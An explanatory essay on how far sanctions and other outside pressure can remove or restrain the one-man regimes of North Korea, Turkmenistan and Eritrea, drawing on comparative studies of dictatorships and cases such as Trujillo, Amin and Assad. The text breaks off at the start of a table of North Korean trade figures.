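# North Korea, Turkmenistan and Eritrea as tests of what outside pressure can do against one-man rule

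## What are personalist regimes, and why test outside pressure on these three?

A personalist regime is a dictatorship in which one leader controls appointments, policy and the security forces, and no party or army can constrain him. Political scientists distinguish it from dictatorships in which a ruling party or an officer corps holds power collectively and can overrule the leader. North Korea under the Kim family, Turkmenistan under the Berdymukhamedov family and Eritrea under Isaias Afwerki are among the most closed states in the world, and one man or one family holds power in each. Other governments have sanctioned, shunned, courted and traded with them in different combinations for more than thirty years, and none of the three regimes has fallen.

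### Party, army and strongman

In 1999 Barbara Geddes, a political scientist at UCLA, sorted dictatorships into rule by a dominant party, rule by the military as an institution, and rule by a dictator whom neither a strong party nor a unified military could restrain. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, extended the scheme to the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people, and added monarchies and some rarer types. They classify regimes by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus. A regime is personalist when one man and a narrow group around him control these. Such regimes became steadily more common over the period and came to rival party rule as the most frequent form of autocracy.

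A general can head either a military or a personalist regime. The regime is military if his fellow officers can restrain him, and personalist if he runs the secret police himself and has jailed his rivals. The degree of repression does not determine whether a regime is personalist. Personalist dictatorships usually score as somewhat more democratic than monarchies and party regimes on Polity, a widely used scale of democracy and autocracy. North Korea, Turkmenistan and Eritrea are far more closed than most personalist regimes.

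Two of the three regimes are also unusual in having survived a succession. Personalist regimes seldom do, and Geddes and colleagues find that leader and regime tend to fail at similar rates. The Kims have passed power from father to son twice, and Turkmenistan has changed presidents twice since independence without any political opening. Eritrea has had only one president, Isaias, so it has never faced a succession.

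### How to measure one-man rule

Labeling a regime "personalist" or "not personalist" hides change over time, so later researchers score each regime year by year. Song and Wright, in *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective* (2018), built an index from ten yes-or-no questions about the leader, his party and his army. For each question, coders find the first year in which the answer is yes and keep that answer for the rest of the leader's rule. The table lists the questions and the answers for North Korea.

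| Question | Answer | Basis in the North Korean record |
|---|---|---|
| Did the leader come from his predecessor's family or inner circle? | Yes, from 1995 | Kim Jong Il took over after his father, Kim Il Sung, died in 1994 |
| Does high office depend on personal loyalty, and do relatives hold it? | Yes | Kim Il Sung put his younger brother in charge of the party's Organization and Guidance Department |
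| Did the leader create a new party after taking power? | No | The Korean Workers' Party already existed |
| Does he control appointments to the party's executive committee? | Yes | He purged the Politburo of rival factions after they tried to unseat him in August 1956 |
| Is that committee absent or a rubber stamp? | Yes, by 1968 | In 1966 he had abolished the posts of chairman and vice-chairman and become general secretary |
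| Does he rule by plebiscite? | No | North Korean leaders have not done so |
| Does he personally control the security apparatus? | Yes, from 1956 | In 1955 he purged a former interior minister and set up a Pyongyang command outside the normal military hierarchy |
| Does he promote officers for loyalty or shared origin? | Yes, from the start | Veterans of his guerrilla group in Manchuria took most senior security posts |
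| Did he create a paramilitary or guard force of his own? | No | Song and Wright find no such force |
| Has he jailed or killed officers from other groups without a fair trial? | Yes, from 1950 | He ousted Mu Chong, the leading general of a faction with ties to China's Communists |

North Korea meets seven of the ten. Kim Il Sung subdued the army and the security services in the 1950s, and the party only in the 1960s. He also created a Pyongyang command outside the regular army, a classic example of coup-proofing, which means measures that stop officers and officials from uniting against a ruler. Song and Wright count the command as evidence of control over the security apparatus but answer no to the question about a paramilitary force. Another coder might reasonably have answered yes to both.

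Song and Wright combine the ten answers into one score using principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the answers that varies most across regimes. Four items have the most weight: high office depends on loyalty, the leader controls the party committee, the party is a rubber stamp, and the leader personally controls the security apparatus. North Korea meets all four. The score captures 30 percent of the variation in the ten items, so two regimes with the same score can still differ a good deal.

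North Korea's score is more telling when compared with those of communist China and Vietnam. Mao Zedong reached a high level of personal power in China, but his party had begun to reassert itself by 1973 and purged his family's faction after his death. In Vietnam, Lê Duẩn's personal power never rose above the average for dictatorships. North Korea's score stayed high after its founder died. The data end in 2010, before Kim Jong Un took over.

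Several other datasets class North Korea as a civilian-led or single-party dictatorship because their categories are based on formal institutions, and the country has a ruling party and a leader who did not rise through the army. Geddes and colleagues treat it as a hybrid of party and personalist rule. The classification matters because party regimes last longer on average than other dictatorships. If the Workers' Party still helps hold the regime together, North Korea's long survival is weaker evidence about how one-man rule stands up to pressure.

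The same argument applies to Eritrea, which a coder would call a party regime if they looked only at its single legal party, the People's Front for Democracy and Justice. According to Geopolitical Monitor, an international affairs outlet, the army and the security services report directly to Isaias, rival security bodies overlap, and reshuffles and disappearances keep officials in line. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Eritrea* (2026) reports that the legislature has not met since 2010 and that Isaias has never put the country's constitution into effect. This evidence supports a clear yes to Song and Wright's question about the security apparatus and a probable yes to their question about a rubber-stamp party.

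Turkmenistan is harder to classify because, according to Human Rights Watch's *Turkmenistan*, it is closed to independent scrutiny. The president inherited the office from his father, which meets the question about family succession, and the country's near-unanimous elections come close to rule by plebiscite. Geopolitical Monitor classes its ruler as personalist, along with those of North Korea and Eritrea. All of this rests on descriptions from outside the country, which are thinner evidence than the histories of the Kim purges. Codings that end in 2010 don't cover the current president.

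### Why a small circle is cheap to keep

Every dictator depends on some people whose cooperation he cannot do without. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, who developed selectorate theory, call these people the winning coalition; "key supporters" is the plainer term. They come from a larger group, the selectorate, which includes everyone with a formal part in choosing the leader. A ruler keeps his key supporters loyal through patronage, meaning the money, goods and posts he gives them in return.

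Private rewards work best when a ruler needs few supporters. A ruler with $100 million to distribute can give 1,000 key supporters $100,000 each. If he needed 100,000 supporters, each would get only $1,000, and he would do better to spend the money on roads and schools that benefit everyone. The size of the selectorate, the pool from which he draws supporters, also matters. A supporter who helps a rival into power may collect a reward at first, but he then competes with the whole selectorate for a lasting place. With 1,000 places and a million candidates, his odds are one in a thousand. He therefore stays loyal for much less than $100,000, and the ruler keeps the difference.

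If this is right, sanctions that halve national income do little to a ruler who can still find the comparatively small sum that his key supporters cost him. Geddes and colleagues accept that the group whose support a dictator needs is central, but they doubt that its size is all that matters. A junta leader and a personalist dictator may depend on equally small groups, yet only the junta's members can check their leader. They also object that the theory treats the sizes of its two groups as fixed, so it cannot explain how one kind of regime turns into another.

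### The three countries

| | North Korea | Turkmenistan | Eritrea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | Kim Jong Un, since 2011 | Serdar Berdymukhamedov, since 2022 | Isaias Afwerki, since 1993 |
| Route to power | Succeeded his father | Succeeded his father through a controlled election | Led the independence movement |
| Population | About 26 million | 6.4 million | 3.7 million |
| Income | No reliable figure | Middle-income on official data | Among the poorest in Africa |
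| Main export | Coal, until UN bans in 2017 | Natural gas | Gold, copper and zinc |
| Chief trading partner | China | China | China |
| Freedom House score out of 100 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Freedom House, an American organization, rates countries' political rights and civil liberties in *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), which covers 2025. Its analysts give each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators. China scored 9 and Russia 12. Freedom House's *Turkmenistan* (2026) gives the country one point, for the right to own property and run a business. Its *Eritrea* (2026) gives three points, for safeguards against corruption, religious belief and personal social freedoms. Neither country gets any points for its elections, press or courts. The score measures how free people are, whoever is responsible, so Sudan, where two armed forces are at war, also scored 1.

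**North Korea** has had three rulers, all from one family. Economic figures are so scarce that the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of Economic Freedom* (2026) leaves national output, income per head and the trade share blank. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; North Korea* (2026) describes economic decline and worsening hunger among ordinary people in 2025, while the government gave priority to weapons. The weapons program has continued despite these shortages.

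**Turkmenistan** gained independence in 1991 under its last Soviet-era party chief, Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled until he died in 2006. Gurbanguly Berdymukhamedov succeeded him and passed the presidency to his son Serdar in 2022, through a vote that NK News, a specialist outlet on North Korea, put in quotation marks as an "election". The father kept a powerful post, so the family's power extends beyond the presidency. Human Rights Watch saw no progress on human rights after the handover. The state dominates the economy, which depends heavily on gas exports.

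**Eritrea** has held no national election since it separated from Ethiopia in 1993. The government closed all independent media in 2001 and requires citizens to perform national service that often lasts their entire working lives. Isaias turned 80 in 2026 and has named no successor. Geopolitical Monitor suggests this is deliberate, since an heir would give ambitious officials someone to gather around while Isaias is still alive.

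### "Self-reliance" as a slogan

Each of the three governments advertises its independence. North Korea's official doctrine, *juche*, is usually translated as "self-reliance". Eritrea's leaders use the same English word for their economic policy, and Turkmenistan emphasizes its "permanent neutrality". Taking these claims at face value would prejudge whether outside pressure can work, because outsiders would have nothing to withhold from a country that needed nothing from them.

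The record does not support the claims. Soviet and Chinese backing helped Kim Il Sung consolidate his rule. Turkmenistan must find foreign buyers for its gas. Eritrea's government relies on illicit markets for revenue and foreign exchange, according to Geopolitical Monitor. The Eritrean Ministry of Information reported in *President Isaias Afwerki holds talks with President Vladimir Putin* (2026) that the two men met at the Kremlin on October 30, 2026, and in *President Isaias Afwerki Meets Chinese Special Envoy* (2026) that Isaias received China's envoy for the Horn of Africa in Asmara six days later. A state news service has good reason to make its president look sought after, and a meeting is not a loan or a shipment of arms, but a government with these contacts is not isolated. A protecting state is a foreign state that supplies, shields or trades with a regime others are trying to pressure,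 and each of these rulers has had at least one power willing to deal with him.

### What the test is

Outside pressure means anything foreign states or organizations do to remove, weaken or restrain a ruler, such as sanctions, trade bans, public censure and military threats. An external check is outside pressure, or the presence of rival states, that actually limits what a ruler can do or how long he stays in power. Governments have put a great deal of pressure on these countries, North Korea above all, but it is much less clear whether that pressure has worked as a check.

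The regimes of Kim, Isaias and the Berdymukhamedovs are useful tests of outside pressure because these rulers answer to few people at home, so whatever restrains them should come largely from abroad. In a party regime, by contrast, colleagues can drop a leader whose quarrels abroad harm them too much. The three countries have also been treated differently, which allows comparison. The United Nations has sanctioned North Korea since 2006 and sanctioned Eritrea from 2009 to 2018, while Turkmenistan has faced no comparable campaign and has had buyers for its gas.

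This reasoning has two weak points. The first is that restraint can have causes other than foreign pressure, such as poverty, caution or the wishes of the few people the ruler does depend on. A ruler may not invade his neighbor because he lacks the fuel, for example. The second is survivorship bias, the error of drawing general lessons only from cases that lasted. Geddes and colleagues estimate that dictators last about seven years on average before they are ousted, and that regimes last about twice as long. Isaias has ruled for 33 years, and the North Korean regime has stood for more than 75. These three cases can show in detail how a regime withstands pressure, but finding out how often pressure succeeds requires the statistical record of personalist rulers in general.

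It also matters what "success" means. Arguments about sanctions often run together three outcomes that need separate verdicts:

- **Removing the ruler.** He loses power, whether through a coup, an uprising, an invasion or a negotiated exit.
- **Changing a policy.** He stays, but does something differently: he frees prisoners, limits national service, or lets citizens renew their passports abroad.
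- **Limiting harm to others.** He stays and his aims stay the same, but he can do less damage beyond his borders, for instance because other states intercept his weapons shipments or deter an attack.

Removing a dictator often does not end the dictatorship. His circle may stay in power, as when Hosni Mubarak took over in Egypt after assassins killed Anwar Sadat in 1981. A new dictatorship may replace the old one, as in Iran in 1979, or democracy may follow. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War brought down the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. In HeraldNet's *It's a free country* (2026), Freedom House researchers called the outlook for democracy highly uncertain even after Nicolás Maduro had lost power in Venezuela and Ali Khamenei in Iran.

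The three aims can also conflict. According to Geddes and colleagues, 69 percent of personalist dictators who leave office face exile, prison or death, against 37 percent of leaders in party regimes. Even when democracy follows the fall of a personalist regime, only 36 percent of its leaders escape all three. A ruler facing those odds has little reason to negotiate his departure. Geddes and colleagues suggest that cutting aid might nudge a party or military regime toward democracy, but that a personalist ruler would probably also need an offer of safe exile. They also cite what they call preliminary evidence that a dictator who expects punishment after his fall may be more inclined to attack a neighbor to rally support at home. Pressure meant to bring him down could therefore put neighboring countries in more danger.

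## Does outside pressure usually weaken personalist rulers?

Political scientists who compare dictatorships under sanctions mostly find that personalist rulers are easier to unseat than other dictators. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright made the main case for this in *Dealing with tyranny* (2010). They argue that a ruler's vulnerability to sanctions depends on where he gets his money, much more than on how much ordinary people suffer.

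### The argument from revenue

A personalist ruler buys loyalty with patronage, and much of the money for it comes from abroad through aid, customs duties and payments from foreign companies for the right to mine or drill. These sources suit him because they take far fewer officials to collect than an income tax, so he may never have built a tax service that could reach farmers, shopkeepers and wage earners. Von Soest (2023), in the research review *How Authoritarian Regimes Counter International Sanctions Pressure*, reports that personalist regimes often cannot tax on a large scale and so tend to rely on aid or on rents, the income a state draws from its natural resources.

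Sanctions reduce this income. When donors suspend aid or foreign buyers stay away, the ruler loses revenue that he cannot easily replace at home. He then has less to give officers and officials and must choose whose share to cut. Those who receive less have less reason to protect him, and some may back a rival or press him to step down.

According to Escribà-Folch and Wright, party and military regimes adapt to sanctions by collecting more tax and shifting their spending toward repression and buying off possible opponents. Monarchies respond more like personalist regimes, because they too depend on outside money to fund patronage.

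The argument conflicts with selectorate theory, which implies that a small circle stays loyal even when the rewards shrink. If the ruler with $100 million and 1,000 key supporters gets $70 million from abroad, and sanctions halve that part, he has $65 million left, or $65,000 for each supporter. The cut is painful, but a supporter with little hope of a place under the next ruler would still do better to stay. He has reason to leave only if he expects to keep his place, perhaps because he is one of the plotters, or if he thinks others are about to desert and doesn't want to be the last one defending a ruler who is going to fall. A shortage of money therefore matters partly because insiders take it as a sign that the ruler may not last. Von Soest makes the related point that the composition of the ruling circle matters more than its size.

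### Testing it on sanctions from 1960 to 1997

Escribà-Folch and Wright tested the argument on sanctions episodes and authoritarian regimes from 1960 to 1997. They used survival models, which estimate the risk that a ruler loses power in a given year if he has held on until then. In a hypothetical case, a ruler who faces a 5 percent risk each year has about a 60 percent chance of still being in office ten years later. If sanctions doubled the risk to 10 percent, his chance would fall to about 35 percent. Sanctions could therefore do rulers serious harm and still leave about a third of them in office after a decade.

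Governments choose whom to sanction, so simply comparing sanctioned rulers with others can mislead. If governments mostly sanction rulers who already look shaky, many of those rulers would have fallen anyway, and the comparison will make sanctions look more effective than they are. It can also make them look less effective, because rulers who fear sanctions may give in at the threat, leaving only the most stubborn to be sanctioned. Escribà-Folch and Wright therefore used selection-corrected models, which estimate what makes a ruler a target alongside what makes him fall, and allow for hidden factors that affect both. The correction works best when the researcher can find something that changes the odds of sanctions without directly changing the odds of a fall, and such factors are rare.

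With that correction, they found that sanctions destabilized personalist dictators more than other dictators. Sanctions made personalist rulers more likely to lose power both through regular changes of ruler, which follow the country's own rules or customs, and through irregular ones, such as coups. In single-party and military regimes, sanctions had little effect on whether the leader stayed in power.

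The study's dates limit how well it applies to the three countries. By 1997, Eritrea and Turkmenistan had been independent for only a few years, and the United Nations had not yet sanctioned any of the three. Sanctions have also changed. Von Soest writes that after the UN embargo on Iraq caused severe hardship in the 1990s, the UN and Western governments turned to targeted measures against particular industries, firms and people, although recent measures against Iran, Russia and Syria have again been broad. Freezing a minister's bank account does not cut a government's revenue the way losing a major aid donor does, so the argument from revenue applies more to broad pressure than to targeted sanctions.

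Oil is also a difficult case. Its revenue goes straight to the state, as the argument requires, but oil is easy to sell to someone else. Von Soest classes resource income among the things sanctions can cut off more easily, but this is true only if the main buyers cooperate or the sanctioning states can stop tankers and payments.

### What counts as losing power

Nikolay Marinov's *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?* (2005), published five years before *Dealing with tyranny*, covered leaders of all kinds, including democrats. Using data on many countries over many years, Marinov found that economic pressure did destabilize the leaders it targeted. He argued that this matters even when the aim is only a change of policy, because a leader who can defy sanctions without risking his position has little reason to give way.

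Amanda Licht, a political scientist at Binghamton University, argued in *Hazards or Hassles* (2015) that limited data and modeling choices had probably inflated such estimates. Leaders who face sanctions or threats of sanctions may already have been at more or less risk of losing office than leaders who face neither, so she estimated and adjusted for that prior risk. She also asked whether a leader who leaves office has really lost his supporters.

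Most data on leaders record the date and manner of their exit. In such data, a president who dies of natural causes and leaves the office to his son looks much like one whom voters or soldiers threw out. In the online appendix to *Hazards or Hassles*, Licht instead considered the outgoing leader's relationship with his successor. She treated the successor as an heir if he was a relative, a protégé or a member of the same party faction, and news reports showed no rift between them. If the successor was a rival, she counted the exit as a failure. She also counted as failures all irregular exits and all resignations under severe political pressure, such as unrest or fear of a coup, even when an heir took over. She recorded no failure for other leaders, who left the data on the day they left office.

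| How the leader left office | Exits | Exits Licht counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Regular means | 672 | 441 |
| Irregular means | 182 | 182 |
| Natural death | 52 | 7 |
| Retirement through ill health | 13 | 3 |
| Foreign intervention | 8 | 8 |
| Suicide | 1 | 0 |
| All | 928 | 641 |

Nearly a third of all exits were not failures by Licht's standard. Among autocrats who had faced sanctions or threats, 18 percent of exits were handovers to an heir. Marinov counts the death of François Duvalier in Haiti in 1971 as a failure, but Licht does not, because his son Jean-Claude succeeded him and kept the dictatorship going for another 15 years. Her list of heirs also includes Kim Jong Il, who succeeded Kim Il Sung in 1994 while North Korea was under sanctions, and Bashar al-Assad, who succeeded his father Hafez in Syria in 2000. It would be wrong to count either of those successions as evidence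 that sanctions had worked.

Licht's scheme also has oddities, such as counting the end of Bill Clinton's presidency in 2001 as a failure because a rival party's candidate replaced him, even though the constitution barred him from running again. Another dataset, by Brett Ashley Leeds and Michaela Mattes, tracks whether a new social group has taken power. For autocracies, it records a change only when the type of regime changes. Licht thinks this standard may understate the effect of outside pressure, since one general can overthrow another without changing the type of regime.

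Using new coding and accounting for leaders' prior risk of losing power, Licht found a much smaller effect than earlier researchers had and concluded that sanctions rarely destabilize their targets. Von Soest nevertheless calls the link between sanctions and the fall of rulers and regimes one of the field's most solid findings, and he cites Licht's article in support. Both can be right if sanctions raise a leader's risk of losing power, but seldom by much.

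Licht's result does not refute Escribà-Folch and Wright, because she estimated an effect for leaders in general, and a small average could hide a larger effect on personalist dictators. Her point about coding weakens one part of their evidence, since a regular change of ruler in a personalist regime may be a transfer within the family, as Turkmenistan's was in 2022. Their finding on coups and other irregular exits is safer, because a coup is hard to mistake for an orderly succession.

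### Concessions from rulers who stay

Estimates of how often sanctions get a ruler to change a policy differ widely. Von Soest compares a well-known study by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, which found that sanctions reached their goals in about a third of cases, with Robert Pape's 1997 estimate of 5 percent. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of success. Pape counted only complete compliance, and he excluded cases in which military force might explain the result.

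Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti's *Aid Sanctions and Hybrid Regimes* (2026), a Banque de France working paper that reprints a 2025 journal article, uses a lower standard. It covers 309 sanctions episodes between 1990 and 2018 and records progress whenever the target conceded at least part of what the sanctioning government or organization had demanded. It does not estimate how much the sanctions contributed to the concession, so some of the progress may have had other causes. Personalist regimes were the most common type of target, with 110 episodes.

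They were mainly interested, though, in how open a regime was. They compared closed autocracies with hybrid regimes, which hold multiparty elections and tolerate some opposition but abuse civil rights and put few limits on the executive. The hybrid regimes were significantly more vulnerable to sanctions, and vulnerability tended to rise with openness. This is probably because voters, legislators and opposition parties can turn economic discontent into political pressure. Leaders of hybrid regimes also often have more supporters to satisfy and less control over the economy.

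This may help explain why personalist rulers look weak in the statistics. Personalist dictatorships tend to be a little more open than monarchies and party regimes, so the average personalist ruler may face an opposition newspaper, a noisy legislature or an election he could lose. Part of his apparent weakness may therefore come from his regime's openness rather than from his personal control of it. North Korea, Turkmenistan and Eritrea have none of that openness, so these results suggest that outside pressure should be less effective against them than against a typical personalist regime.

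Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti also found that suspending aid to hybrid regimes worked at least as well as conventional economic sanctions. They had expected this for practical reasons. A donor that suspends aid saves money, whereas a government that bans trade hurts its own companies, which may then lobby against the ban. Smugglers can profit from a trade embargo, but only another donor can replace lost aid. Economic sanctions worked less well against wealthier countries, while wealth did not seem to reduce the effect of aid suspensions.

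Oil remains a gap in the newer evidence too, because data on oil production and exports were missing for many of the episodes. Libya shows why that gap matters. Muammar Gaddafi ran a highly personal regime on oil money. In 1992 the UN banned arms sales to Libya and flights to and from it because he refused to hand over two men accused of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. A year later it froze some Libyan assets and banned the sale of some oil equipment to Libya, but it never banned the sale of Libyan oil. Gaddafi gave up the suspects for trial in 1999 and stayed in power for another 12 years. That fits von Soest's observation that authoritarian rulers are more likely to accept a limited and clearly defined demand than one that threatens their hold on power, such as a demand for free elections.

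### How Trujillo, Amin and Assad fell

The statistical studies treat each fall as a single event, but individual falls usually have several causes. The case of Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic comes closest to Escribà-Folch and Wright's account. He had ruled since 1930, mostly with American approval. In June 1960 his agents tried to kill the president of Venezuela with a car bomb. The members of the Organization of American States broke off diplomatic relations and stopped arms sales, and in January 1961 they extended the ban to oil, trucks and spare parts. The United States also put a special fee on Dominican sugar, which was the country's main export and a large part of Trujillo's own fortune.

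On May 30, 1961, gunmen ambushed Trujillo's car and shot him dead. Several of the conspirators had served in his army or government, and some had personal reasons to hate him, such as his killing of their relatives. American officials had been in touch with the plotters and given them a few pistols and carbines. Sanctions had weakened Trujillo, and outside pressure helped persuade men close to him that he had become a liability, but they had to kill him to be rid of him. His family kept control of the armed forces for almost six months afterward. The regime ended only when American warships appeared off the coast, threatening force, and the last of the family left.

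Economic pressure contributed much less to Idi Amin's fall in Uganda. Amin seized power in 1971, expelled most of the country's Asian population the following year and oversaw the killing of a very large number of Ugandans. Coffee earned nearly all of Uganda's foreign exchange, and the United States bought about a third of the coffee. Congress banned those imports in October 1978. By the end of that month, Amin's troops had invaded northwestern Tanzania. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, sent his army to drive them back and then to advance into Uganda with Ugandan exiles. They defeated Amin's forces and the troops Libya had flown in to save him, and took Kampala in April 1979.

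The coffee ban can't explain much of Amin's fall, since it was only weeks old when the war began. It may have made paying his soldiers harder, and units of his army had already mutinied. Some historians think he attacked Tanzania partly to deal with that unrest. If they are right, trouble among his own supporters helped cause the war that removed him, much as Geddes and colleagues would fear. But a foreign army removed him, and he might well have survived the loss of the American market if Nyerere had not decided to march on Kampala.

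Syria offers the clearest evidence of how much protecting states matter. Bashar al-Assad endured heavy sanctions for years with the help of powerful allies, then lost power within two weeks when they could no longer help him. The United States and the European Union imposed sweeping sanctions in 2011, after he turned his army on protesters, and Europe, which had bought most of Syria's oil exports, stopped buying. Iran supplied credit, fuel and fighters, its Lebanese ally Hezbollah also sent fighters, and Russia began bombing Assad's opponents in 2015. By 2020 he had regained most of the country's large cities.

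By late 2024 Assad's protectors were in trouble elsewhere. Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader and much of its command and had struck Iran directly. Rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked on November 27 and took Aleppo within days. In early December Assad ordered a 50 percent pay raise for career soldiers, but it came far too late, and many of his soldiers went home. He fled to Moscow on December 8 as the rebels entered Damascus.

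Sanctions had contributed to those soldiers' poverty, along with the war, the loss of the eastern oil fields and the collapse of banks in neighboring Lebanon, where many Syrians kept their savings. These causes are hard to separate. The military balance changed in the autumn of 2024, when the sanctions had been in force for 13 years, and the pressure that shifted it fell more on Assad's protectors than on him.

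### Why have these three lasted?

Researchers find personalist rulers more vulnerable to sanctions than other dictators, yet Isaias, the Kims and the Berdymukhamedovs are still in power. One possible explanation is survivorship bias, and a rough calculation shows that some regimes would last this long by chance. Autocratic regimes last about 14 years on average. If each had a one-in-fourteen chance of ending every year, then of the 280 regimes that Geddes and colleagues counted, about 24 would last at least 33 years, as Isaias's has, and about one would last at least 75 years, as North Korea's has.

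The real expectation is lower, since many of the 280 regimes began too recently to have reached those ages. Even so, chance could easily produce regimes that last as long as Eritrea's or Turkmenistan's. It is less likely to produce one that lasts as long as North Korea's, though that is still possible. The calculation also assumes that every regime is equally fragile, which is almost certainly wrong. Fragile regimes disappear early, so the old ones that remain are likely to be sturdier than average. Survivorship bias therefore doesn't rule out real advantages that helped these three survive.

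Protecting states are one such advantage, and Assad's case is strong evidence that they matter. The sanctions on him stayed in place throughout, so they cannot explain why he survived until 2024 and then fell. But a protector must be both able and willing to give the help a ruler needs. Amin had one too, and Libya's troops could not save him. Trade by itself is weaker protection. China, the main trading partner of North Korea, Turkmenistan and Eritrea, also bought oil from Venezuela, and Nicolás Maduro still lost power there.

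Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti's data contain four sanctions episodes against North Korea, four against Eritrea and just one against Turkmenistan. We can therefore learn very little from the Berdymukhamedovs' survival about whether sanctions would work against them, and the explanation is needed mainly for the other two countries.

The remaining explanation is that sanctions have not cut off the money these rulers depend on. The evidence is fairly direct in Eritrea. The UN sanctions of 2009 to 2018 banned arms sales and provided for travel bans and asset freezes on named people and firms, but the government could still sell its gold and copper. Isaias also has poorly paid national service, which is in effect a tax collected in labor, and no foreign government can cut it off. Personalist rulers are supposed to be vulnerable because they cannot raise more revenue at home, but national service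 gave Isaias a way to do so without a tax agency.

North Korea departs from the standard picture in a similar way. Its ruling party reaches into workplaces and neighborhoods, so the regime can extract goods and labor and punish dissent much as a party regime would. None of the three rulers depends on Western aid to pay his officials, so withholding aid, which Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti found useful against hybrid regimes, is of little use here. Von Soest writes that sanctions can hardly affect targets as isolated and repressive as North Korea.

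Cutting the main source of revenue doesn't guarantee a ruler's fall either, because he may still control enough of what remains to provide for his inner circle. From 1990 the UN embargo stopped almost all of Iraq's legal oil sales, and from 1996 Iraq could sell oil only under UN supervision. Saddam Hussein nonetheless stayed in power until an American-led invasion removed him in 2003. He smuggled oil and ran the ration system on which most Iraqis depended for food. Von Soest describes such dependence as a common side effect of sanctions, since a government that hands out scarce goods becomes more important to the people who need them.

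North Korea is the only one of the three countries whose main export, coal, the UN has tried to shut off completely. The UN did not ban North Korean coal exports outright until August 2017, 11 years after its first sanctions on the country. By then the regime had carried out five nuclear tests.

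## What have decades of sanctions achieved against North Korea?

North Korea has been under American sanctions since the Korean War began in 1950 and under United Nations sanctions since 2006. But its worst economic shock came after 1991, when it could no longer count on cheap supplies from its ally, the Soviet Union. Within a few years, hundreds of thousands of North Koreans had died of hunger. No sanctions since then have done as much damage, so the 1990s give the best idea of how much hardship the regime can survive.

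### The Soviet collapse and the famine

In the late 1980s more than half of North Korea's trade was with the Soviet Union, which sold it oil and machinery on easy terms. In 1991 Moscow began asking for hard currency at world prices, and by 1993 imports from Russia had fallen to about a tenth of their earlier level. Farming suffered badly because North Korea has little good land and had made up for it with chemical fertilizer, electric irrigation pumps and tractors, all of which needed fuel or parts from abroad. China covered some of the shortfall but sharply cut its grain exports in 1994, and floods destroyed much of the 1995 harvest. Most city dwellers depended on state rations, which soon stopped arriving in much of the country.

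South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea, estimates that the North's economy shrank every year from 1990 to 1998, by almost a third in total.

The number of deaths is much less certain. When Goodkind and West (2001) studied the question, guesses ranged from about 200,000 to 3 million or more. They projected the population forward using death rates from two sources, but got contradictory answers. They then used indirect evidence, the pattern of deaths in China's famine of 1958 to 1961 and surveys of malnutrition among North Korean children, to estimate 600,000 to 1 million deaths. *Famine in North Korea Redux?* (Haggard and Noland, 2008) gives the same range, or 3 to 5 percent of the population.

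Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012), in *Demographic Changes in North Korea*, estimated excess deaths by reconstructing the country's population between the 1993 and 2008 censuses and comparing it with a projection of what would have happened without the famine. They attribute 240,000 to 420,000 deaths to the famine, and 600,000 to 850,000 to worsening living conditions over the whole period. Some of the disagreement over the death toll may therefore be about where the famine ended and a longer decline began. The method also relies on two censuses taken by a government that had good reason to hide deaths.

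Even by the low estimates, the famine was a catastrophe, but it did not bring down the regime. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report North Korea* (2026) notes that the state's monopoly on force weakened in the 1990s but faced no serious internal challenge. The leadership disbanded an army corps in the northeast in 1995, amid unconfirmed reports of a plot. It kept order largely through surveillance and violence, including public executions, and tolerated the markets where people now bought their food. Officials later profited from these markets, and local governments now collect fees at about 450 of them, although North Korea officially abolished taxes in 1974.

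Kim Jong Il did not reverse the policies that had left the country exposed. According to *North Korea's 1990s Famine in Historical Perspective*, the Soviet, Chinese and Cambodian famines followed sudden and radical economic change, whereas North Korea's came without any major policy change.

The famine is an imperfect test of outside pressure, because outsiders also helped the regime through it. From 1995 the United States, South Korea, Japan, China and the UN sent large amounts of food. As the aid arrived, the government bought less grain abroad, which in effect freed money for other imports. No foreign government was trying to use the hunger to force Kim out. A cutoff without the aid might have ended differently, though it would also have killed many more people.

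### UN sanctions, 2006 to 2017

The Security Council first sanctioned North Korea in October 2006, days after its first nuclear test, and demanded that it give up its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. The Council has never demanded that the Kims give up power, but Dursun Peksen, a political scientist at the University of Memphis, writes that American sanctions during the Cold War were meant to destabilize the regime.

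| Date | What prompted it | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | First nuclear test | Bans on trade in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile parts, and on luxury goods for the elite; asset freezes |
| June 2009 | Second test | Wider arms ban, cargo inspections, a Panel of Experts to monitor compliance |
| March 2013 | Third test | Restrictions on banking and on couriers carrying cash |
| March 2016 | Fourth test | Ban on coal and iron exports, except for "livelihood purposes" |
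| November 2016 | Fifth test | Coal exports capped at about $400 million or 7.5 million tons a year, whichever was lower |
| August 2017 | Two launches of intercontinental missiles | Complete ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| September 2017 | Sixth test | Ban on textile exports, a first cap on refined oil, no new permits for North Korean workers |
| December 2017 | Another intercontinental missile | Refined oil capped at 500,000 barrels a year and crude at 4 million; ban on selling North Korea machinery and metals; workers to go home within 24 months |

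Until 2016 the Security Council mostly targeted parts for the weapons program, its suppliers and the people running it. The state could still sell coal to China. The resolutions of 2016 and 2017 targeted the country's income, where Escribà-Folch and Wright would expect pressure to hurt a personalist ruler.

The exemption for "livelihood purposes" let importers buy North Korean coal as long as the money did not go to the weapons program, which is almost impossible to check when the state owns the mines. China bought about 22 million tons in 2016, more than the year before. Its recorded purchases stopped only after the Security Council set a firm limit and then a complete ban.

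### What the sanctions did to the economy

Sanctions had a large effect on recorded trade. The trade figures in the table come from South Korea's trade-promotion agency, which compiles them from the customs records of North Korea's trading partners. They exclude trade between the two Koreas. The growth estimates come from the Bank of Korea.

| Year | Exports ($ billion) | Total trade ($ billion) | Change in output (%) |
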